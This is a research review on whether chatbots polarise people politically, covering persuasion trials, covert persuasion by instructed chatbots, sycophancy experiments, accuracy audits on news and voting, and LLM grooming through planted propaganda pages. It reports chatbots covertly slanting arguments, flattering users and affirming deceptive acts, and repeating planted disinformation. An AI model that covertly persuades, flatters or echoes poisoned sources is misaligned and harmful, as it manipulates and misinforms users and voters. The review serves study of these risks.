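The 4 and 15 points are a guess based on the British experiments. Opponents of the chatbot's side moved 15.2 points and participants as a whole moved 9.4, so if half were opponents, the rest moved about 4. In the American election study, chatbots promoting a person's own candidate also had little effect. People who already agree have less room to move and have probably heard the arguments before. This limits how far an agreeable chatbot can push its users in one conversation, although the chatbot may make them more certain of the position they already hold. None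 of these experiments let people choose their own persuader, so the last two rows of the table remain untested.

The same text can still polarise its readers if only one side accepts it. In the history experiment, summaries with a liberal slant moved liberals, moderates and conservatives to the left by similar amounts, between 0.18 and 0.21 points, so the distance between them hardly changed. Summaries with a conservative slant moved conservatives 0.17 points to the right but had no significant effect on liberals, which probably widened the gap between the two.

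Chatbots might affect what people do more than what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Across two experiments with 14,779 people in total, the persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one and 19.7 in the other, compared with chatbot conversations about something neutral.

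The strategies that changed opinions most were not the best at producing petition signatures. Telling the chatbot to supply facts about the issue was among the most effective ways to change opinions, but it produced the fewest extra signatures of the eight strategies in the second experiment. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported it. If each party used a chatbot that urged its supporters to act, politics could become more contentious even while surveys showed almost no change in the distance between the parties. However, signing a petition takes only a name and an email address, and the experiments didn't test anything as demanding as joining a campaign.

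### From paid participants to everyday use

Nearly all these people talked about politics because researchers paid them to. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in the election study knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, which could have made them more wary than ordinary users. But they also had nothing else competing for their attention. In the British experiments, people needed only two turns to earn their fee but took seven on average, so many apparently found the conversations interesting once they had begun, though this doesn't show that they would have started one at home.

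In the summer of 2026, Velez and colleagues tested persuasion under conditions closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for a further eight weeks. One group kept the ordinary chatbot. Another unknowingly got a version that argued against their opinion of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The third also kept the ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

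Velez and colleagues wanted the hidden persuasion to have a good chance of working. They chose basic income as the topic because few Americans have firm opinions on it and it is relevant to everyday questions about jobs and money. They also chose capable models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) had compared chatbots from four companies and found that Claude models tended to be the most persuasive.

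| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The hidden persuasion had about a tenth of the effect of the open conversation, and the 1-point change in support for basic income was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect was small mainly because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested questions to everyone's home screen, but 40 percent still never saw a mention. A chatbot would have had even fewer chances to persuade people on other political subjects, since immigration came up in 0.3 percent of conversations and abortion in 0.04 percent.

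Even among people who did receive the hidden arguments, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, only a fifth of that of the open conversation, so lack of exposure doesn't fully explain the difference. The hidden arguments were short, with a median of 54 words naming basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more opportunities to persuade them received more than twice as many persuasive messages, but their opinions didn't shift any further. This counts against the idea that small nudges add up, at least over eight weeks.

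The comparison also favours the open conversation, because the final survey measured its effect within minutes, whereas some users had last seen the hidden arguments weeks before. Among people whose conversations gave an opening for the hidden arguments within a day of the survey, the estimated effect on those who received them was 0.14. If the effect of the open conversation faded at the rate seen in the British experiments, it would also fall to about 0.14 within a month, which is roughly four times the average effect of the hidden persuasion rather than ten times.

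Users of the slanted chatbot were slightly more likely than the others to call their chatbot biased and slightly less willing to continue using it, although they used it about as much during the study. A company that tried harder to persuade would risk losing more users. But Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company could also change the chatbot's training or the sources it searches, and give it a general political slant instead of a single cause.

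The experiment is strong evidence against the fear that a company can secretly change millions of minds on a chosen policy by slipping arguments into unrelated conversations. It is less informative about people who bring up politics themselves. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. Only 0.51 percent concerned elections or voting, but 5.75 percent, or about one in 17, touched on politics, public policy or social issues. At that rate, someone who starts three conversations a day would have about five such conversations a month. But politically engaged people, who are harder to persuade, probably have most of them.

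## Whether chatbots make people more extreme or more hostile

The persuasion experiments tested whether people move towards a position that a chatbot was instructed to defend. People concerned about polarisation worry more about a chatbot that defends whatever its user already thinks. Such a chatbot might make people's views more extreme, make them more certain of those views, or make them dislike their opponents more. Researchers have measured all three effects, usually straight after one short conversation, and one often appears without the others.

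### Political flattery

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test, which consisted of three experiments with 3,285 people in total. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The chatbot had instructions to validate the user's opinion of gun control in one group, instructions to question it in another, and no special instructions in a third. A control group talked about cats and dogs.

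*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a flattering chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme, while a disagreeable one made them 2.28 points less extreme. The flattering chatbot also raised people's certainty by 4.04 points. GPT-4o without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity, which surprised the researchers.

If supporters and opponents of gun control each became 2.68 points more extreme, the gap between them would grow by about 5.4 points. That is a lot for one short conversation, if it lasts. But participants rated their attitudes just before and after talking, so the effect could have faded by the next day.

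The second experiment used GPT-5 to extend the test to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini to test two parts of flattery separately: some chatbots gave users facts that supported their opinion, and others just told them they were right. Flattering and disagreeable chatbots had different effects on extremity only when they supplied facts. People enjoyed the flattering ones because those chatbots told them they were right.

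Removing the compliments from a chatbot might therefore make it less pleasant without making it less polarising. The harm comes from leaving out the other side's facts, which is harder for users to notice. Participants thought the flattering chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. The audit by Fu and colleagues showed that some models already leave out such facts without being told to flatter.

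### Certainty

People can become more certain without becoming more extreme. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, an ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together but also made them more confident that they had made the right decision. Some of that confidence was justified, since people who used the chatbot were 0.12 standard deviations more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. A rise in certainty is therefore weak evidence of sycophancy, because good advice also makes people more certain.

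*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a three-week trial in which 1,364 Americans talked to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day, or to none. The conversations were about personal matters such as relationships and careers. Users of the flattering chatbot were more certain of their views than users of the challenging one, but no more certain than users of the neutral one. Their certainty stayed level or fell slightly over the three weeks, so the trial gave no sign that flattery makes people more certain over time. They also did not rate themselves more favourably against the average person, whereas people in experiments by Rathje and colleagues did so after one conversation.

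This is evidence against people growing steadily more certain, at least about personal matters. But the researchers erased the chatbot's history after each session, and people could discuss a different problem each time. They did not test what happens when someone returns to one political grievance for months with a chatbot that remembers it.

The flattery did make people less satisfied with their social lives. Users of the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one, although they spent just as much time with other people. By the end of the study, they were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends or family. The argument that the effects are small assumes that friends and relatives will contradict a flattering chatbot, which they can't do if people stop asking them.

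### Flattery in personal quarrels

The best-known evidence on sycophancy concerns quarrels between individuals. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or broke the law. An earlier version of the paper reports a test on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of them on average.

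The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people talked to either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot about a real quarrel from their own lives. Those who talked to the flattering one rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. The Decoder reports that in letters to the other person, 75 percent of participants apologised or admitted fault after talking to the non-flattering chatbot, compared with 50 percent after talking to the flattering one.

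Part of that difference may have arisen because criticism from the non-flattering chatbot made people humbler. The experiments had no group without AI, as Conlon and Schwardmann point out, and in one of them the non-flattering reply told people they were in the wrong. A further experiment with 1,099 people, by the same team as the three-week trial, compared flattery with a strictly neutral chatbot. After one conversation, flattered people did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's point of view less, than people who had used the neutral chatbot.

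None of the quarrels in these experiments was political, so the results make political hostility a plausible effect of flattery but don't measure it. A flattering chatbot seldom mentioned the other person's perspective, and it might also encourage a conservative to forget how a liberal sees a strike or a tax. The effect may be weaker in politics, because people have usually heard their opponents' arguments many times, whereas a chatbot may provide the only outside view they get on a quarrel with a flatmate.

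### Delusional users

A few people have much worse experiences. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an analysis of the chat logs of 19 people who said that using a chatbot, mostly ChatGPT, had harmed them psychologically. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. A team led by Jared Moore of Stanford University classified the messages by 28 kinds of behaviour, such as telling users they were geniuses, and found that more than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic.

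That is about 20,600 messages per person and 82 per conversation, far more than anyone exchanges in an experiment lasting a few minutes, so short experiments can't rule out such spirals. But the team studied only people who reported harm, so the logs can't show how common spirals are or whether flattery caused them. Others may have received just as much flattery without being harmed.

Severe cases also require different evidence from shifts in mass opinion. If long conversations made one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users delusional, 120,000 people would be affected. That would be a serious public health problem, but a poll of 5,000 users would more likely than not include none of them. A shift of 2.68 points in everyone's opinion of gun control would make no one noticeably unwell, but it could change what a legislature is willing to pass.

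### Chatbots with orders to moderate

Chatbots may also be able to persuade people to take more moderate views. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) tested this in December 2024 with 811 Americans. They rated how far the United States should support Ukraine, from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). Walter excluded people who chose the midpoint, which was to keep support at its current level. One group then talked for six minutes with a version of GPT-4o that had instructions to move them to the midpoint and fact-checked arguments for that position.

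This group ended 0.39 points closer to the midpoint than the control group. The gap between its liberals and conservatives shrank 15 percent, from 1.86 points to 1.58. Most people in both groups didn't change their answer, so the whole effect came from a minority. The effect was still significant a month later, when Walter asked the question again in a survey disguised as an unrelated study.

Walter calls the control group's chatbot neutral, but it was instructed to make people feel validated and leave with "stronger confidence in their chosen stance". The control group therefore also tested flattery, and the gap between liberals and conservatives in that group did not change. This is some evidence against Rathje and colleagues' result. However, a seven-point scale can miss a small shift, and people who had already answered 1 or 7 could not give a more extreme answer.

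Users of the moderating chatbot became more moderate in their opinions and said they understood their opponents better. But they liked their opponents no more than the control group did, and thought them no closer in moral values.

In August 2025 Walter compared the chatbot with two alternatives, this time on immigration. Some participants talked to a person who would earn a dollar for moving them towards the midpoint. Others read a page listing the arguments available to the chatbot and the human persuaders. All three groups ended closer to the midpoint on average. Those who read the page moved most, but there was no reliable difference between the groups. People enjoyed talking to the chatbot most, but the arguments seem to have been what moved them. Some of the movement may not be persuasion, because there was no untreated group, and when researchers leave out everyone who starts at the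 midpoint, random changes in people's answers will bring some of the rest towards it.

Moderation is also a questionable goal on matters of fact. A chatbot that moved everyone to the midpoint on whether vaccines cause autism would reduce polarisation but make many people's beliefs less accurate.

A chatbot's manner may affect people's hostility more than their opinions. In *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) had chatbots argue against the most polarised views of 1,035 American adults, on topics including gun regulation and energy policy. People who heard counterarguments became less extreme than people who talked about something unrelated to politics. A chatbot that acknowledged their views and asked questions also made them feel warmer towards people who disagreed with them and more willing to talk to them. Slachmuijlder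 (2026) points out in *Designed to Agree* that this worked even though participants knew they were talking to an AI.

### Chatbots that speak for the other party

People avoid political opponents partly because they expect the conversation to be unpleasant. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) measured this reluctance by offering 608 Americans a choice between a three-minute conversation with someone from the other party and some time thinking about their own death. On average, people found the conversation as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of thinking about death. When a chatbot played the opponent, this fell to 5.06 minutes.

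They then had 500 Democrats and Republicans talk for ten minutes with a chatbot playing a typical member of the other party. The subject was how much people care about the environment when they shop. Participants' warmth towards the other party rose by 4.3 degrees on the 100-point thermometer, and their estimates of what its members believed became more accurate.

The chatbots did not accurately represent the people they played. On a scale from 1 to 5, real Republicans averaged 3.73 on these environmental questions, while the chatbot that played a Republican would have scored 3.08. But Democrats had imagined Republicans as even less environmentally minded than the chatbot, so its exaggerated portrayal still corrected their view. The same exaggeration could mislead people on a subject where they already know roughly what their opponents think.

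That test had no control group, and participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. A later experiment with 679 Democrats had control groups. Participants who talked to the chatbot playing a Republican rated Republicans at 29.2 degrees, compared with about 17 for those who discussed cats and dogs or played a video game. In a second sample, of 1,104 Democrats, the immediate effect was 0.46 standard deviations, but a week later it was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Combining the two samples gives a small lasting effect of 0.12 standard deviations.

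In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) investigated why only some of these conversations work. In September 2025, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue and described their position on it. A chatbot then presented itself as a member of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. The figures below show the difference, in degrees, from conversations in which the chatbot posed as a member of the participant's own party and agreed with them.

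| What the chatbot appeared to be | Warmth towards own party | Warmth towards other party | Gap in warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagreeing | −2.3 | +0.8 | −3.1 |
| Other party, agreeing | −1.0 | +4.3 | −5.3 |
| Other party, disagreeing | −0.7 | +2.3 | −3.0 |

The gap narrowed most when the chatbot's opinion was not the one people expect from its party. A chatbot from the other party that agreed with participants made them like that party more, while one from their own party that disagreed with them mostly made them like their own party less. The second effect counts as a reduction in affective polarisation by the usual measure, but it doesn't make anyone friendlier. The result for chatbots from the other party that disagreed is doubtful, because it disappeared among participants who correctly identified the chatbot's position.

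People's own positions didn't change in any of these conversations. Walter's chatbot changed opinions but not warmth, so a chatbot can evidently affect either without the other. The table also suggests that agreement can reduce hostility when it seems to come from the other side, although an ordinary chatbot doesn't present itself as a member of any party.

The gap in warmth was 47.5 degrees before the conversations, so even the largest effect closed only about a ninth of it. After a month, the differences in warmth were no longer significant. The redesigned social media feeds that Stray and colleagues tested narrowed the gap by only 1.5 degrees, but people used them in daily life for months. The effect of a single conversation is probably weakened by what people hear about the other party in the following weeks.

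It also isn't clear how much the AI adds. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026), 527 Americans argued either for or against their own opinion in two sessions, 14 days apart. Most argued with a chatbot, while 58 wrote an essay alone. Overall, the chatbot reduced hostility no more reliably than the essay did, though with so few essay writers the study could have missed a moderate difference. People who defended their own opinion against a chatbot softened more than those who argued the other side. But the same conversations lowered support for democratic norms compared with writing an essay, so warmer feelings don't always come with better democratic attitudes.

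### AI between people who disagree

AI can also help opponents talk to each other. In 2023 Lisa Argyle and her colleagues paired Americans who disagreed about gun regulation for an online conversation. In some pairs, a language model suggested more respectful wordings to one person before they sent a message. The other person then rated the conversation more highly and became more willing to respect opposing views, though opinions on guns stayed the same.

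A year later, researchers at Google DeepMind tested a mediator they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups of British participants wrote their opinions on a contested question. A language model drafted a statement meant to win the whole group's support, the members criticised it, and the model revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. However, members never had to face one another, so they may have agreed on a statement without learning to get along with the people who objected to it.

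More recent evidence suggests that chatbots can prepare people for conversations with real opponents. Lira Luttges and colleagues had 1,069 people talk for five minutes with a chatbot that either discussed immigration as a supporter of the other party or discussed cats and dogs. Everyone then chose between talking to a real opponent for three minutes and thinking about death for three minutes. Sixty-seven percent of those who had discussed immigration chose the opponent, compared with 61 percent of those who had discussed cats and dogs. The difference is modest, but it is more convincing than a rating of warmth because people had to do what they chose. The chatbot would be much more useful if conversations with real opponents had longer-lasting effects than conversations with the chatbot.

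### Chatbots without special instructions

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers' instructions to the chatbot determined the direction of the effect. The results show what a company could make a chatbot do, but most people use chatbots that nobody has told to flatter or moderate their political views.

The few tests of ordinary chatbots have found little sign that they divide people. Conlon and Schwardmann read the experiments by Rathje and colleagues as showing that standard models had no effect on the political issues tested. But each group in the gun control experiment had only about 270 people, so a small effect could have gone undetected. In Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment, the ordinary chatbot reduced differences between people. To check that it was typical, they sent the opening messages from its conversations to 102 other models from 17 companies, which were about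 as sycophantic on average. They also found no sign that newer models were becoming more sycophantic. However, few of their 30 tasks were political. They had also written instructions to make their chatbot resemble ChatGPT, so they weren't quite testing a chatbot as its owner supplies it.

Users can also give a chatbot their own instructions, and many might ask for flattery. The team that ran the three-week trial let 500 people try unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots for personal advice. Of these users, 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Yet Slachmuijlder reports a Collective Intelligence Project survey of more than 2,000 people in 70 countries, in which 77 percent wanted AI to be better at offering other viewpoints and correcting them. People may want to hear other opinions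 in principle and still prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. The two groups were also considering different subjects, and someone may reasonably want comfort about a divorce but criticism of their views on tax.

The same survey found that chatbots were nearly three times less likely than social media to make people doubt their beliefs. This could be because chatbots flatter people, or because people ask them about things like recipes and spreadsheets, which don't involve their beliefs.

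Trials lasting weeks haven't settled the question either. The three-week trial did not cover politics, and the eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot. Economists have paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks and then compared their political views with those of people who stayed. A similar experiment with regular chatbot users would be far more informative than another study of a ten-minute conversation.

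### Reddit before and after ChatGPT

Another way to study ordinary use is to look for a change in public debate after chatbots arrived. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, examined 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people in r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The team compared the three months before that date with the three months after, then subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier, when ChatGPT didn't exist:

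effect = change in 2022–23 − change in 2021–22

The subtraction removes anything that happens every winter, such as a lull at Christmas. The team measured political slant by counting phrases that Democrats or Republicans favoured in speeches to Congress in 2021. "Gun violence", for instance, counts as liberal and "illegal immigrants" as conservative. They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative).

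After ChatGPT's release, comments by liberal users moved about 0.003 to the left, and those by conservative users moved about 0.003 to the right. Comments also became less hostile. Their toxicity, which a language model scored from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.002.

These shifts are tiny. Wang and colleagues say that the change in slant would put a typical partisan comment among the 30 percent most extreme on its side, but that is mainly because most comments have slant scores close to zero. The average toxicity score was 0.173, so a fall of 0.002 is a reduction of about 1 percent.

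The subtraction can't remove the effects of events that happened only in 2022, such as the midterm elections on 8 November. The team repeated the analysis with false release dates three weeks, six months and a year too early, and found no similar polarisation. This makes the midterms a less likely explanation for the change in slant, but they could still explain some of the improvement in manners, since an election campaign filled much of the period before the release in 2022 and none of the same period in 2021. The comments also became more polarised immediately after the release, when few Reddit users can have been using ChatGPT to write them.

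The team's explanation is that people used ChatGPT to write replies, which echoed the posts they were answering. A liberal replying to a liberal would sound more liberal, and a liberal replying to a conservative would sound more moderate. Most replies on political forums go to people on the same side, so the overall effect would be more polarisation. Two results support this. Slant changed most among people who commented less often, whose writing also changed most in ways that suggest AI use. Replies that looked AI-written also leaned further towards the post they answered.

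The second result depends on a poor detector. It gave the average comment only a 28.6 percent chance of being human, although about three-quarters of the period studied came before ChatGPT. The team then labelled the 30 percent of comments with the lowest scores as AI-assisted, a share they chose rather than measured. People who write long, conventional sentences must have written many of those comments, and they may also be more inclined to agree with the post they are answering.

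Even if ChatGPT did cause the changes, it may have changed only what people wrote. Someone who pastes a polite, one-sided reply into a forum may hold the same opinions as before and dislike the other party just as much. Wang and colleagues also interpret their results as changes in content rather than belief. The content could still influence the people who read it. Comments that appeared to be human-written also became less hostile, and the team thinks users may have been adapting to a more polite forum.

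## Whether chatbot answers are accurate and varied enough

If chatbots are to supply shared facts, as some hope, their answers must be accurate, and varied enough to include ideas most people don't yet accept. Researchers have tried to measure both accuracy and variety.

### What people learn from chatbots

Most accuracy tests score answers without checking what anyone learned from them. An exception is *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The team first surveyed 2,499 British adults in the four days after the July 2024 general election. About 32 percent of chatbot users, equal to 13 percent of eligible voters, had asked a chatbot for information relevant to their vote. Of the people who used chatbots for politics, 87 percent found them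 accurate and 62 percent found them politically neutral.

To test whether that trust was justified, the team had 1,147 people each research two subjects chosen at random from climate change, immigration, criminal justice and covid policy. Some used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral) and others a search engine. Everyone rated true and false statements about all four subjects before and after their research, so the two subjects a person hadn't researched served as a comparison.

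Researching a subject made people believe true statements more and false ones less, and chatbots worked about as well as search engines. The benefit of research was 0.26 on the study's statistical scale, and using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed it by 0.02. The uncertainty range for that difference is −0.09 to 0.13, so chatbots could have been anywhere from about a third less useful than search to about half again as useful. Chatbot users were also slightly quicker, taking 18 minutes on average compared with 20 for search users.

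Both kinds of research made people agree more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones, by similar amounts. People who move to the left after using a chatbot may therefore be responding to the available evidence and commentary rather than to the chatbot's own slant.

In a further experiment with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction left people less well informed than ordinary GPT-4o did. The team also found no effect on extremism, but they counted only people who crossed the midpoint of the scale, so they would have missed anyone who moved from mild to strong support. The result therefore doesn't contradict Rathje and colleagues' finding that flattery makes opinions more extreme.

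The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concludes that widespread concerns "may be somewhat exaggerated". That is fair for the topics in the experiment, on which scientists and journalists have published a lot. The study is weaker evidence about local or very recent events. The chatbots it tested were also older than today's, most of which can search the web. Searching gives them newer information but also exposes them to whatever people have put online.

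### Errors about news and voting

In 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded news answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in a test run by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. They found a significant problem of some kind in 45 percent of the answers. One report was headlined *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, but only 20 percent had a major accuracy problem, such as an invented detail or outdated information. Bad sourcing was more common, at 31 percent, and included crediting a news outlet with something it hadn't reported. Gemini had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing.

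According to ASIS International, the share of chatbot answers with significant problems fell from 51 percent in an earlier BBC test to 37 percent in the BBC's part of the new test. This comparison uses only the BBC's part because the EBU and BBC warn against comparing the earlier results with those of all 22 broadcasters. The graders had an interest in the outcome, since people who get their news from a chatbot may stop visiting the broadcasters' sites.

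DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that the broadcasters hope to continue the research on a rolling basis. The closest equivalent from 2026 comes from Forum AI, whose researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that almost 36 percent of answers about elections contained at least one factual error. A rate this high can occur even when few individual claims are false, because long answers make many claims. If an answer makes 20 claims and each has a 2 percent chance of being false, it will contain at least one error about a third of the time.

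Voting rules are a harder test, because they differ between American states and even counties, and often change between elections. McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, on a test of seven AI services run for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9 percent of answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). In 5.9 percent of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The error rate was about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT.

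Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, because the researchers had run part of the test through a connection meant for software developers. IFPG said it had compared that connection with the website and got similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. OpenAI's objection seems to concern a separate test, in which NPR pressed chatbots to suggest candidates.

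States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI answers twice. In late 2025, 7 to 8 percent of answers contained a factual error, and in early 2026 none did. But many answers were incomplete, and ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9 percent of answers about races for governor. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six free models in June on voting in ten states. In English, GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89 percent of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84 percent, while the other four models scored between 61 and 66 percent.

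| Test | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| States United, early 2026 | Factual errors about voting | 0% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Wrong or outdated about voting, in English | 12% |
| IFPG, October 2026 | Wrong or outdated about voting | 13.9% |
| EBU, 2025 | Major accuracy problems, on news | 20% |
| Forum AI, 2026 | At least one factual error, on elections | almost 36% |

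The error rates differ so much mainly because the tests used different chatbots, questions and definitions. States United asked two of the better-performing chatbots a small set of routine questions about three states. De la Fuente and colleagues deliberately chose states with recent changes or disputes, and asked each question only once. No single error rate applies to all chatbots, and which chatbot someone uses can matter more than whether they use one.

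A wrong deadline can keep someone of any party from voting, but it doesn't give the parties different beliefs about the world. These chatbots did well on the claims that do divide the parties, such as that noncitizens vote in large numbers or that officials tamper with voter rolls. When de la Fuente and colleagues put such claims to them in leading questions in English, no model affirmed more than 4 percent. Muse Spark, Meta's model, gave ambiguous or hedged replies to 22 percent.

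Across the six models, 55 percent of Spanish answers about procedure were accurate and complete, compared with 71 percent of English answers.

### Pages planted for chatbots to find

Chatbots can refute famous falsehoods partly because many people have already refuted them in print. Propagandists have a better chance of influencing chatbots' answers on subjects that few others have written about.

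Some websites now publish pages for software to read. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the Pravda network, about 150 sites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. If an AI company trains a model on these pages, the model may learn their claims, which researchers call LLM grooming. A chatbot that searches the web can also repeat claims from a planted page when a user asks about its subject. This can happen as soon as a search engine has indexed the page, without training a new model.

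In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33 percent of answers. An academic audit the following month, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found that they did so in 5 percent of 416 answers, which came from four chatbots asked 13 questions. The audit criticises NewsGuard for using obscure questions and for counting answers that identified a claim as disinformation. Only 8 percent of the audit's answers cited a Pravda site, nearly always in reply to questions about details that only such sites had covered. Researchers call a subject with little reliable coverage a data void.

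Later results fit that explanation. Lawfare reports that when NewsGuard asked leading chatbots about the Bucha massacre, which was heavily covered worldwide, all except DeepSeek correctly called it a Russian atrocity. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) tested six chatbots on 15 newer falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran, such as the claim that Ukraine had shelled its own historic monastery. The chatbots debunked them about three-quarters of the time. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) covers subjects chosen because mainstream outlets had ignored them. On these subjects, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated false or contested Kremlin-aligned claims in 70 percent of its answers and Mistral Large in 71 percent.

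Articles from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organisation, had an effect between those extremes. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) reports that the British think tank Demos collected 3,000 answers from five models. About one in six answers supported or amplified the foundation's claims, 31 percent used them without mentioning their origin, and 52 percent refuted them.

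Chatbots should be compared with search engines, because people would otherwise use those. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, even though NPR counted a page of search results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links did, and Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the claims they covered. More Americans read such summaries than use chatbots.

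*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a system for auditing models on a much larger scale than earlier studies. Greene and Shapiro found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work had suggested, and that more than half of the answers presenting the Kremlin's account also cast doubt on it. They attribute the earlier alarm mainly to small samples.

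If one political question in a thousand falls into a data void that propagandists have filled, and chatbots repeat the planted claim 70 percent of the time, then seven political answers in 10,000 contain planted material. The one-in-a-thousand figure is a guess, and none of these tests measured whether anyone believed what they read. But planting claims this way is cheap, and a campaign targeting one small country or one obscure official doesn't need to reach everyone.

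The language of the question also affects which sources a chatbot uses. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers about Latvia's parliamentary election that year. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6 percent of the time, compared with 4.0 percent for answers in Latvian. The share didn't rise before the election, which suggests that it reflects how chatbots choose sources more than a campaign aimed at the vote. A chatbot can cite a source without presenting its claims as true, but Latvia has a large Russian-speaking minority, and neighbours who ask the same question in different languages could get different facts. Audits that test only English would miss this fragmentation.

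NPR reports that Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers once the articles are in the training data. A debunking that few people read may still be worth writing if a chatbot will repeat it.

### Counting distinct claims

Measuring variety is harder than measuring accuracy, because two answers can make the same claims in different words. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by counting distinct claims. They asked 27 systems about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to the Berlin Wall, using 200 phrasings for each topic, such as "write me an essay about...". A language model then split the answers into about 70 million claims, and another program grouped two claims together if each implied the other. For example, "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "1989 was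 the year the Berlin Wall came down" would count as one claim.

The number of groups alone would be a poor measure, since a system might make one claim constantly and a hundred others once each. Wright and colleagues borrowed a formula that ecologists use to measure the variety of species in a forest:

variety = exp(−Σ p ln p)

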